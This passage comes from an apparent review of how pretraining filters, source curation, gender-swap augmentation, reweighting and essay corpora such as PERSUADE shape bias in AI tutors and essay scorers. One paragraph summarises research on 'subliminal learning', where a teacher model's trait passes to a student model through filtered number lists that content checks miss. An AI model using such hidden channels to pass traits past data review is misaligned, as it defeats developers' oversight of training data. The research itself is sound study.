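| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after each repair. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more examples of abuse represents abuse more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. They found the lowest toxicity at 10% 4chan data and warn against treating the 25% version as a recommendation. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the best share for a commercial model could be quite different.

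Some reported gains from "safe" pretraining come from combining filtering with other methods. Maini and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks designed to draw out harmful answers from 38.8% to about 8%, but besides filtering, they rewrote harmful pages, added examples of polite refusals and tagged dangerous passages. They rewrote pages because deletion loses information. One page in their data showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and they turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. An AI history tutor trained without such pages would have less information about racism to draw on.

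These measurements do not detect the kind of bias found in classroom tools. A toxicity score would not flag a story in which Maria needs John's help, or a comment that steers a Hispanic student toward writing about family, because neither is abusive. Reducing those patterns would require filtering out stereotyped sentences or changing how often each group appears in each role.

Filtering may also work better on some kinds of content than others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about biological threats left models with a lasting lack of knowledge of the subject, and speculates that this works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Casting Maria as the weak student seems closer to a tendency, so deleting some of the text that encourages it might achieve little.

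### The missing link to classroom tools

None of these studies traces a tutor's comment, a grade or a behaviour plan to a filter. Dodge and colleagues came closest to connecting C4 with a model's behaviour. A question-answering model built on C4 favoured Jewish people over Arab people when asked, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that this difference caused the model's bias, and they did not test whether the word list had widened the gap.

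Outsiders can seldom find out how the training data for commercial models was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention how developers filtered harmful text. Disclosure has not improved much. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, states that the model's developers removed sexual content and personal data, but not which filter they used or how much text it deleted.

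Researchers could test the effect of C4's word list directly, because C4 is public both with and without that filter. They could train one model on the filtered version and another on the same number of tokens from the unfiltered version, then give both models the same answers in standard and African American English. Frauen and colleagues point out that retraining a full-size model for every choice of data is often infeasible, but Li and colleagues trained each of their small models in under 12 hours on 16 processors. Models that size write poor feedback, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities the models assign to words such as "intelligent" or to a high mark. Training each version several times would show whether the difference exceeded ordinary variation between runs.

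### Choosing sources instead

A developer can also choose which sources to include instead of collecting web text and filtering it. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) did this for the *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, the open part of the training data for a Dutch government-funded model. They required each collection to be useful, have a licence that allows commercial use, and contain little harmful or biased text. These criteria ruled out Reddit and most of Common Crawl, as well as Wikipedia because of its licence.

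The corpus has about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion in other languages (mainly German and Danish) and 232 billion of computer code. Municipal council papers make up nearly two fifths of the Dutch text. Other Dutch sources include court rulings, old books and letters, translated YouTube transcripts and a small collection of school materials. After a first check of web text for open licences, Van Oort and colleagues verified the licences of the largest websites by hand and kept 37 million words.

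They write that by choosing curated and moderated sources they "hope to reduce the amount of harmful bias", but they do not test whether this works. They report tokens by source and language but not by the groups the text describes, and they do not evaluate any model for bias.

About three quarters of the English tokens come from public-domain collections such as old books and newspapers, which probably describe women and Black people in the language of their time. Van Oort and colleagues admit that the Dutch archives, which hold works at least 100 years old, contain a lot of harmful content, but they kept them for their historical value. Council papers and court rulings are also skewed, since they record some residents as speakers and others mainly as defendants or subjects of policy. Leaving out a source can have mixed effects on bias, as Yahia and colleagues found with Reddit.

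After choosing the sources, van Oort and colleagues also filtered the text to remove personal data, harmful language and duplicates. They rated the risk of each collection, and high-risk collections generally appear less often in training. A language filter may score a Dutch dialect as less Dutch and delete it. Their main protection against this was to read examples near the cut-off and adjust the threshold for each collection. This manual work is feasible for a few dozen collections from known institutions, but hardly for the millions of websites in a general crawl.

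## Balancing and rewriting training text

After choosing and filtering a corpus, a developer can also edit the remaining text so that it mentions groups more evenly and contains fewer stereotypes. Görge and colleagues, a team led by the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, built a four-step program for this and tested whether it made models less biased. They ran it on Small Heap, a 50-million-token corpus of news, Wikipedia articles and other web pages, to reduce bias by gender, age and religion, but did not test race.

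### Counting the groups

The program starts with a list of words for each group. For gender, GPT-4.1 proposed more than 1,100 female and 1,300 male words. Görge and colleagues kept 324 pairs that occurred often in Small Heap, and one reviewer cut these to 142. Each word had to name the group and nothing else, which ruled out "nurse" for women and "European" for Christians. Only 19 words for middle-aged people remained, because a word like "parent" fits several ages.

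The rules also exclude personal names because a name only hints at a person's group. This is sensible for counting, but it means the program does not record, for example, how often struggling students are named Maria.

The second step scores how evenly the groups appear:

DR = ½ × the sum over all groups of | group's words / all groups' words − 1/M |

Here M is the number of groups, and a DR (demographic representation) score of 0 means that they appear equally often. Small Heap contains 235,461 female words and 592,243 male ones, which are shares of 28.4% and 71.6%, so

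DR = ½ × (|0.284 − 0.5| + |0.716 − 0.5|) = 0.216

The highest possible score for M groups is 1 − 1/M, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five. Görge and colleagues give the maximum as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups. Their own score for five religions, 0.41, is higher than the maximum of 0.2 that 1/M would give.

To check the score, they applied it to a version of Small Heap in which other researchers had replaced many gendered words with neutral ones, and the score fell to 0.145. It also barely changed once the lists had about 30 words per gender. But the score counts gendered words without considering the roles they are linked to, so a corpus in which every engineer is "he" and every nurse is "she" could score a perfect 0.

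### Deleting stereotyped sentences

In the third step, a small model flags sentences that may contain a stereotype. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then answers a fixed list of questions about each one, such as whether it describes a whole group or one person, and whether it describes a lasting trait or a single action. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1, and the program deletes sentences that score above a threshold. A claim that men are not interested in raising children scored 0.86.

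The program was right on 79.9% of 134 sentences that people had labelled. A program that flagged nothing would have been right on 77%, because people found a stereotype, mild or strong, in only 31 of the sentences. Görge and colleagues also picked the threshold that worked best on those same sentences, so the 79.9% may overstate how accurate the program would be on new text.

Some of the errors resemble those of the web filters. "He's a muslim somali immigrant" scored 0.72, and a sentence in which a speaker calls some people "racist, sexist, homophobic" scored 0.99. Görge and colleagues accept such false alarms because deleting too much does not hinder the removal of stereotypes. The program deleted only 2.6% of the sentences that mentioned gender, but some of what it deleted was ordinary text about minorities.

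### Swapping "he" and "she"

The last step is counterfactual data augmentation. Suppose a corpus has ten sentences about engineers, eight with "he" and two with "she". A program copies each sentence with the other pronoun, which adds eight with "she" and two with "he". The corpus then has ten of each, and a model that reproduces these proportions would be equally likely to use either pronoun for an engineer. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes this method for BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. One of its pairs is "the guy programmed at his computer" and "the woman programmed at her computer".

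Görge and colleagues replaced sentences instead of adding copies, to avoid enlarging the corpus, and swapped only from the more frequent group to the less frequent one. Their simple version swaps each eligible sentence with a probability of 50%. Replacing text this way has a side effect, which shows up if the corpus also has ten sentences about nurses with the opposite ratio:

| Method | Engineers, he / she | Nurses, he / she |
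|---|---|---|
| Original text | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 |
| Add a swapped copy of every sentence | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Replace half of the "he" sentences | 4 / 6 | 1 / 9 |

The careful version accounts for grammar and context. It estimates how many sentences it needs to change and skips any that contain a year or a word such as "president" or "war". A language model usually picks the new word, and a further check rejects results that are ungrammatical or untrue. One reviewer judged 100 sentences from each version and counted leaving a sentence unchanged as correct when a swap would have been wrong.

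| Attribute (original DR) | Version | Sentences changed | New DR | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (0.216) | Simple | 38% | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender (0.216) | Careful | 16% | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age (0.355) | Simple | 34% | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age (0.355) | Careful | 2% | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion (0.409) | Simple | 30% | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion (0.409) | Careful | 6% | 0.378 | 46% |

For gender, the careful version produced a better balance with fewer than half as many changes, probably because the simple version overshot. Changing about 178,000 male words to female ones would have balanced the corpus, but the simple version changed about 190,000 sentences, many of which must have had more than one such word. If it did overshoot, about 62% of the gendered words in its output were female. The score would not show this, because it is the same whichever group is ahead.

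The careful version hardly changed the corpus for age and religion. Writers use "he" and "she" in passing, but they usually mention someone's religion only when it matters to the sentence, so few swaps make sense. The simple version made swaps that didn't, such as turning a Lutheran credit union into a "satsangi" one. Race is probably more like religion than gender in this respect, so the careful version may do little for race.

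### Where a swap goes wrong

Rewriting training text can falsify facts about named people. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a rewriting model on 98,583 passages that people had rewritten by hand, because word-swapping programs produced errors such as "kiss him friends cheek". The model writes fluently, but it turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about an unmarried King Victor. Qian and colleagues accept such inventions in research but warn that the method may not suit tasks that depend on facts. That warning applies to teaching history.

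Swapping gendered words can also turn "The lady is pregnant" into "The man is pregnant". What counts as a correct swap is partly a judgement about values. Görge and colleagues give their checking model the pregnancy sentence as an example to reject. In similar cases, Qian and colleagues kept the rare rewrites in which a person's gender and body parts did not match, in order to include transgender people.

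A swap can also copy a stereotype to the other group. "Women like shopping" becomes "men like shopping", and if the corpus keeps both sentences, it no longer links shopping to women in particular. But swapping "girls are bad at algebra" adds an insult to boys, and a tutor trained on both sentences might discourage boys as well as girls. To avoid this, Görge and colleagues exclude the strongest stereotypes from the swaps, but only those their detector finds.

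### The test against untreated text

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the edited gender data ("B" stands for billion parameters). Researchers often compare a fine-tuned model only with the original, but Görge and colleagues added a control, the same model fine-tuned on a similar amount of unedited text from Small Heap.

They used four standard bias benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than its counterpart. BBQ asks questions that the text leaves open and records whether the answers follow stereotypes. RedditBias compares the probability of comments about different groups, and HONEST counts hurtful sentence endings. These are the results for the largest model:

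| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | CrowS-Pairs (best: 0.5) | BBQ (best: 0) | RedditBias (best: 0) | HONEST (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.641 | 0.112 | −4.75 | 0.147 |
| Fine-tuned on unedited text | 0.603 | 0.016 | −1.16 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuned on simple swaps | 0.631 | 0.056 | −1.41 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned on careful swaps | 0.625 | 0.077 | −1.55 | 0.121 |

Fine-tuning on either edited version of the text improved the model's scores on all four benchmarks, but the unedited text improved them more on three of the four. So most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because ten passes over news and encyclopedia text change the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. Results for the smaller models were also mixed. With Llama 3.2 1B, the edited text produced better scores than the unedited text on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ but worse scores on the other two benchmarks.

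The gaps between the fine-tuned versions are small. Every CrowS-Pairs score is a multiple of 1/320, which suggests a test of 320 sentence pairs. If so, the model fine-tuned on unedited text beat the one fine-tuned on carefully swapped text by seven pairs. The results show no clear benefit from editing on these benchmarks, but they do not show that editing made the model worse. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 60% to about 54%, whether or not the text had been edited.

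Görge and colleagues also built a simpler test, which did show an effect. They had the models complete sentences such as "The engineer is a" and "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 jobs and counted the gendered words. Their DR scores convert into these shares for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Male share, jobs people associate with men | Female share, jobs people associate with women |
|---|---|---|
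| Original model | 79% | 71% |
| Unedited text | 80% | 60% |
| Simple swaps | 36% | 85% |
| Careful swaps | 53% | 74% |

The careful swaps brought the engineers close to balance, unlike the unedited text. But both kinds of swap left nurses more female than the unedited text did, as expected from the example with ten nurses. The simple swaps overshot for engineers as well. Changing the data therefore changed the model, but mostly in the feature that the editing had altered, and the model reproduced the editing's mistakes.

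### Why cleaner data may not give a fairer model

Görge and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data may be too small to undo what a model learned in pretraining. Their dataset had 18.7 million tokens. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) puts Llama 3's training text at about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 800,000 times as much. Görge and colleagues also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's existing parameters and trains a small add-on. They chose it partly because it makes a model forget less, but this may also preserve more of the model's bias.

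Deleting stereotypes also leaves most associations in place, because few depend on an explicit stereotype. A model can learn to predict "he" after "engineer" from thousands of sentences that are each fair. If the model has already learned a stereotype, leaving it out of a small new dataset does not counteract it. Görge and colleagues conclude that developers need to add text that contradicts a model's particular biases.

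Görge and colleagues note that scores on different benchmarks often disagree, and that a single average can hide opposite changes, such as those for engineers and nurses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the datasets behind such tests and finds biases in them. Most cover only English, and crowd workers who write test sentences can bring in their own assumptions. None of the four benchmarks in the Fraunhofer test measures how a model responds to a student, so, as with toxicity scores, a model could improve on all of them without changing its essay comments or classroom stories.

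Positive results from fine-tuning are hard to trust without an untreated control. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender words in news sentences, had Llama 3 8B rephrase them with more context, and dropped the 30% that the model in training found most ambiguous. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 58.0 to 53.4, where 50 means no measured bias. Ordinary swapping reached 55.0 but damaged the model's general language ability far more. The comparison between the two kinds of swapping is useful, but Parihar and colleagues did not fine-tune BERT on the same news text without swaps, so they can't say how much of the 4.6-point drop came from the swapping.

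### Editing the corpus before pretraining

The evidence is better when researchers change the data before training. In 2022, Qian and colleagues used their rewriting model on the whole 160-gigabyte corpus of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, from scratch. The share of word-association tests that detected a significant bias fell from 60.0% to 36.7%, and accuracy on ordinary language tasks stayed the same.

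Their results also varied by benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender score improved from 55.0 to 51.5, but the race score worsened from 53.9 to 57.6. Racial bias fell on the other tests. The rewriting also weakens all associations with a group, including harmless ones, and Qian and colleagues suggest that later work could target only the harmful ones.

Trhlik and colleagues ran the experiment with a stronger control. Training a BERT model takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so they used a smaller related model that trains in about 30 hours on 100 million words, including children's books and speech to children. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by 59%. For the control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. Swapping clearly limited the growth of bias during training, while random duplication reduced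 it only slightly. Both corpora lowered the model's language performance by about the same amount at first. Repeating the training with four random seeds produced the same pattern.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the data cause the bias, because the two corpora differed in content but not in the amount of text added. It fits the finding by Yahia and colleagues that models pick up stereotypes early in pretraining. However, Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet, and their models do not write feedback or hold conversations. The researchers recommend confirming promising methods on larger models. The finding is also of limited use to a company that builds a tutor on someone else's model, since the company does not control the pretraining.

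### When AI writes the training text

Much of this editing relies on language models, which have biases of their own. Görge and colleagues gave the models only narrow tasks, such as choosing one word from a list, to avoid adding new bias. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus. This reduced bias surprisingly little, whereas deleting those sentences reduced it substantially. They suspect that the rewritten text carried over some of Llama's style and biases.

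Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied 4chan text, measured this effect in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies of people in six professions, such as nurse and software engineer, and mixed these with real biographies so that the generated ones made up between 5% and 50% of the data. Fine-tuning on the mixture made the model better at identifying the profession from men's biographies and worse at identifying it from women's. In a hiring test, bias grew over several rounds of generation and fine-tuning, until performance fell for every group.

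Li and colleagues deliberately biased most of the AI-written biographies, so we can infer little about ordinary practice from the size of the effect. But they also included neutral biographies, generated without gender cues in the instructions or any attempt to balance the result, and these produced the largest disparities in the hiring recommendations. A developer who simply asks a model for more examples is doing much the same thing.

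A filter for stereotypes might catch biased biographies, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass between models through text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

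Nief and colleagues found that this happens only under particular conditions. The add-on that LoRA trains must be neither too small nor too large, and the effect vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. The hidden instructions must also match between training and testing. When they did, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the instructions were changed to name ChatGPT, the figure never exceeded 19.9%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results.

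Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, not attitudes to groups of people, so it remains unknown whether a social bias could spread this way. But a tutoring company could easily meet both conditions. LoRA is a common way to adapt a model with less computing power, and a tutor usually runs on one fixed set of hidden instructions, which the company may well include in its training examples. Checking those examples for stereotypes would not reveal a trait hidden in numbers. The company would have to test the finished tutor with the same instructions it will use with students.

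## Student essay collections used to train scoring models

The developer of an essay scorer has more control over the training data than a company that builds a tutor on someone else's model. A general-purpose chatbot grades from instructions, as GPT-4o did in the tests described earlier. A fine-tuned scorer starts from a small pretrained model such as BERT and learns to reproduce the marks that human raters gave to several thousand essays. Whoever assembles those essays decides which students' writing the scorer is trained on and which raters' judgement it learns to copy.

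### Choosing the essays for PERSUADE

Several of the studies already described took their essays from PERSUADE, and companies including Google have used it to develop algorithms. In *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and understanding argumentative and discourse elements*, Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2022) describe selecting the collection's almost 26,000 argumentative essays, written by American students in grades 6 to 12, from a pool of about 500,000. Smith (2025), in *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, puts the pool at about 600,000 essays, supplied by eight organizations and states. In 12,875 of the selected essays, students responded to a text they had read. The other 13,121, which ETS used to test GPT-4o, were written for prompts that required no reading.

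| Design choice | What it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 150 words, with 75% spelled correctly | Enough text to analyse, and little gibberish | Loses very short or heavily misspelled essays, probably including many by beginners in English |
| 15 assignments, seven of them with a source text | Testing a scorer on an assignment it has not seen | Covers only argument, not stories or reports |
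| A mix of students close to that of US secondary schools | Averages that roughly describe the country | Very few essays from small groups |
| Each writer's gender and race, and for most also income, disability and English-learner status | Comparing a scorer's errors between groups | Gaps in the records |

About a fifth of the essays have no information on family income. These gaps matter because they are not random, and some assignments lack the information altogether. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) had to drop 5,370 essays and three of the 15 assignments for this reason in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*.

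PERSUADE's close match to the school population also leaves small groups with few essays. Only 141 essays, about 0.5% of the total, are by Native American students. If the original pool had the same share, it held roughly 2,700 such essays, and the designers could have included many more. They could have added extra essays from small groups to a representative sample, then excluded the extras when calculating national averages.

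### More collections than in 2024

In 2024, Yang and colleagues knew of only two public essay collections with information about the writers, PERSUADE and ELLIPSE. ELLIPSE contains about 6,500 essays by English learners (Crossley, Tian and colleagues, *Measuring second language proficiency using the English Language Learner Insight*). Its raters scored grammar, vocabulary and cohesion separately, while PERSUADE raters gave each essay one overall score.

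At least two more collections now exist. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASAP 2.0, a set of about 25,000 essays by American secondary students. It replaces an older collection that had no information about the writers. *The KLiCKe corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) describes keystroke logs for about 5,000 argumentative texts written by American adults. PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0 both contain source-based essays by American teenagers, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other should first check for essays that appear in both.

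All four collections are American and consist mostly or entirely of argumentative writing. Schools in other countries, and history teachers who want to grade explanatory writing, still have little suitable training data.

### What a scorer learns from the raters

PERSUADE's second version added a score from 1 to 6 for each essay, based on the rubric of the SAT, an American college admission test. *Content vs. Form* (2026) explains that two raters scored each essay independently and a third settled disagreements. Before the third rater's decisions, agreement between the first two was 0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count much more than small ones.

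Training adjusts a scoring model to bring its predictions closer to the scores human raters gave the same essays. Suppose 100 essays are equally good, but raters gave the 50 in standard English an average of 4.0 and the 50 in African American English an average of 3.5. Predicting those two averages gives the smallest squared error, so the model learns the raters' label bias and scores the essays in African American English half a point lower.

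A scoring model that reproduced its raters' prejudice would do well on the usual test of quality, which is agreement with those raters. Using two raters doesn't solve the problem either, because two people with the same prejudice agree with each other and the essay never goes to a third rater.

The teachers who rated the arguments in PERSUADE's first version received anti-bias training, which addresses bias at its source, but Crossley and colleagues report no test of whether it changed their ratings. A paired test like Quinn's, with the same essay in dialect and in standard English, could have shown whether it did. The collection also does not record which essays contain dialect. Smith suggests adding this information to a future version, which would let researchers check whether scoring models or human raters treat such essays differently.

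Different models can learn different biases from the same scores. Yang and colleagues trained nine scorers on PERSUADE and counted the assignments on which a student's group explained a significant share of the scorer's errors. Family income did so most often and gender least. Income explained at most 2.6% of the variation in errors on any assignment for the most accurate scorer, a BERT model, but up to 11% for an older neural network called SKIPFLOW-LSTM.

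Yang and colleagues also conclude that scorers trained on the same assignment they grade are more biased by income than scorers trained on other assignments. That conclusion depends heavily on one scorer, SKIPFLOW-LSTM. Without it, the same-assignment scorers show bias on fewer assignments than the others by two of the three statistical measures, and on more assignments by the third.

### Training on boys, girls or both

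Latif, Zhai and Liu (2023), in *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness*, fine-tuned BERT and GPT-3.5 on students' short answers rather than essays. For each of six high-school science questions, they trained the models on answers by boys, by girls or by both. One question was whether a falling weight that turns a paddle in water would warm the water.

Human raters gave girls slightly higher marks, so the first two columns of figures show how much higher each scorer rated girls than boys. The last two columns show equalized odds, the largest difference between boys and girls in how often the scorer assigns a level correctly or wrongly. A value of 0 means the error rates are the same for both groups.

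| Training answers | Girls' lead, BERT | Girls' lead, GPT-3.5 | Equalized odds, BERT | Equalized odds, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| Boys only | 0.074 | 0.121 | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| Girls only | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Human raters | 0.096 | 0.096 | – | – |

Latif and colleagues conclude that training a scoring model on a single gender makes the gap between boys' and girls' scores wider than it is in human scoring. Their averages support this for only one of the four single-gender models, GPT-3.5 trained on boys. The other three narrowed the gap, which is also an error if the human raters were right.

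The equalized odds results are stronger evidence for mixed training, since the mixed scorers had the lowest values for both models. But those values are still far above 0.01, the limit that Latif and colleagues set for a fair model. The mixed training sets were also larger, with more than 900 answers per question compared with about 350 from boys and 450 from girls. Scorers usually make fewer errors when trained on more examples, whoever wrote them. Training a mixed scorer on only 350 answers would have separated the effect of including both genders from the effect of size.

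### Telling the scorer who wrote the essay

Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested whether a scorer would treat groups more fairly if it knew which group each writer belonged to. They trained one scorer on the essays and the assignment from ASAP 2.0, and another on the same text preceded by the writer's income status, disability, English-learner status, gender and race. Agreement with human raters was 0.727 without the demographic information and 0.656 with it.

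They also ran 19 comparisons between groups and counted a pair as having parity when the scorer's errors did not differ significantly between the two groups. The scorer without the background information had parity in 15 comparisons, and the scorer with it had parity in 12. The three comparisons that lost parity were for income, English-learner status and gender.

| Average score | Human raters | Essay only | Essay and background |
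|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a disability | 2.36 | 2.56 | 2.76 |
| Other students | 3.03 | 3.13 | 3.26 |
| English learners | 2.51 | 2.65 | 2.82 |
| Other students | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Low-income students | 2.77 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Other students | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.39 |

Both scorers gave every group higher marks than the raters did, and the background information raised those marks further. This further rise was 0.04 to 0.07 points larger for the disadvantaged group in each pair. An inflated mark can hurt a student too, if it hides that she needs help with writing.

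The loss of parity is weak evidence, because Ch'ng and Chua did not correct for the number of comparisons. Under a strict correction (0.05 divided by 19, or about 0.0026), only the difference by disability remains significant, for both scorers. The fall in accuracy is the firmer result, and it gives developers no reason to include information about the writers. Including it could also lead to different marks for two students who hand in identical essays. The information is useful for testing a scorer, but this experiment suggests keeping it out of the input.

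### Marking arguments and errors

Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, gave the scoring model added information about the essay instead of the writer. PERSUADE's annotators had marked seven elements of argument, such as claims, evidence and rebuttals, in every essay. Ormerod trained a model to find these elements in new essays and used another program to mark errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar. Ormerod then included these tags in the essay text given to the scoring model.

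Adding argument tags raised agreement with human scores from 0.860 to 0.868, and adding both argument and error tags raised it to 0.866. Error tags alone did not help, perhaps because the program found fewer errors than Ormerod expected. He left out PERSUADE's ratings of how effective each element was because the raters' agreement on them was only 0.316. Such low agreement could also make it hard to train a scorer to give a separate mark for argument.

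Ormerod also reports a standardized mean difference for each group, which by his formula compares the scorer's average for the group with the human raters' average. With both kinds of tag, this figure moved from −0.43 to −0.21 for Native American students and from −0.59 to −0.54 for English learners. By this measure, English learners would have received more than half a point less than the raters gave them.

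That reading is hard to reconcile with other results. Yang and colleagues' BERT scorer, also trained on PERSUADE, showed no significant tendency to score low-income students too high or too low on any of the 12 assignments, yet Ormerod reports −0.36 for these students. His figures look much more like the ordinary differences between groups in human scores. They can be compared with Ch'ng and Chua's averages from ASAP 2.0, where the overall human average was about 2.97. Scores in such collections typically have a standard deviation of a little over one point, so points and standardized differences are roughly comparable.

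| Group | Ormerod's figure, no tags | Human average minus overall average, ASAP 2.0 | Scorer minus human raters, ASAP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | −0.59 | −0.46 | +0.14 |
| Students with a disability | −0.51 | −0.61 | +0.20 |
| Low-income students | −0.36 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Black students | −0.17 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| White students | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Asian students | +0.44 | +0.35 | +0.07 |
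| Native American students | −0.43 | +0.22 | +0.06 |

Except for Native American students, Ormerod's figures have the same direction and roughly the same size as those in the middle column, and they do not resemble the scorer's errors in the last column. They therefore probably show how far each group's marks were from the average of all students. If so, a figure closer to zero means a smaller gap in scores but not necessarily in errors. Publishing the same figures for the human scores would make it possible to confirm this.

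The two changes also differ less than they seem to. The tags raised the scorer's marks for all students by about 0.04 on the same scale, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.05 change for English learners. The change for Native American students is larger, but the test set had only 73 of their essays, and raising the marks of fewer than 20 of those by one point would produce it.

### Giving a small group more weight

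A scorer trained in the usual way minimizes its average error over all essays. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, show that each group's influence on the training is then proportional to its share of the data. With 900 essays by fluent speakers and 100 by English learners, the fluent speakers have nine times as much influence. Reweighting multiplies each essay's error by

weight = all essays / (number of groups × essays in the group)

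| Group | Essays | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 900 | 1,000 / (2 × 900) = 0.56 | 500 |
| English learners | 100 | 1,000 / (2 × 100) = 5 | 500 |

Suppose fluent speakers wrote 90% of the essays containing a certain sentence pattern and English learners wrote 10%, the same shares as in the whole collection. Raters gave these essays an average of 3 when a fluent speaker wrote them and 4 when an English learner did. If the scorer can't tell the two groups apart, its best single prediction is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1, which is 0.9 too low for the English learners. Weighting the groups equally raises the prediction to 3.5, which is half a point too low for English learners and half a point too high for fluent speakers. Reweighting moves some of the error to the larger group but doesn't help the scorer tell the groups apart.

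The weights also make the scorer depend more on the 100 essays by English learners, so a careless mark on one of them counts nine times as much as one on a fluent speaker's essay. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 360 here, so the 1,000 weighted essays are roughly as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Oversampling, which copies each of the 100 essays several times, has the same drawback.

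Weighting by group can even fail to help the students who need it most. In the science test data that Wang and colleagues used, only 3.76% of English learners' answers had high scores. At that rate, about four of the 100 essays would be strong. A weight of 5 makes those four count as 20, but it also makes the 96 weaker essays count as 480, and these link English learners' phrasing to lower marks.

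### Adding strong essays by English learners

Wang and colleagues therefore try to create the missing examples. A language model rewrites a strong answer by a fluent speaker in the style of a real English learner's answer, keeping the scientific content. A second model discards results that do not look like student writing. On answers from the California Science Test, the method reduced the under-scoring of strong English learners without lowering overall accuracy, and it worked about as well as adding real answers.

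The method assumes that an answer's content can be separated from its style. Wang and colleagues support this by showing that a program can partly distinguish English learners' answers from others with the same score, which they attribute to style. But two students can earn the same score for different ideas, so the program may be detecting differences in content. A model's imitation of learners' English may also be a caricature, which is why UPchieve stopped rewriting its tutoring transcripts in dialect. The filter helps with this only if it was trained on a good range of real answers.

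In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) train a scorer on matched pairs of essays to reduce bias against English learners. They aim to teach it to distinguish complex sentence structure, which deserves credit, from surface errors in grammar. This reduced the bias against highly proficient English learners by 39.9% and improved accuracy. About 60% of the bias remained, so if the scorer had been marking these students half a point too low, it would still be marking them about 0.3 points too low.

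A collection may not record which students are English learners. Cock and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, tested a method that could help. Their models used records of how students used learning software to predict who was at risk of doing badly. One version oversampled combinations of demographic groups, and the other grouped students by behaviour and oversampled the rarer groups. Both reduced bias, and the second needed no demographic information. A developer could similarly balance an essay collection by sentence length or type of error, which would include English learners whose schools never registered them as such. But the method would need to be tested on essay scoring, which is a different task from predicting success from activity records.

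### Which groups the remedies can help

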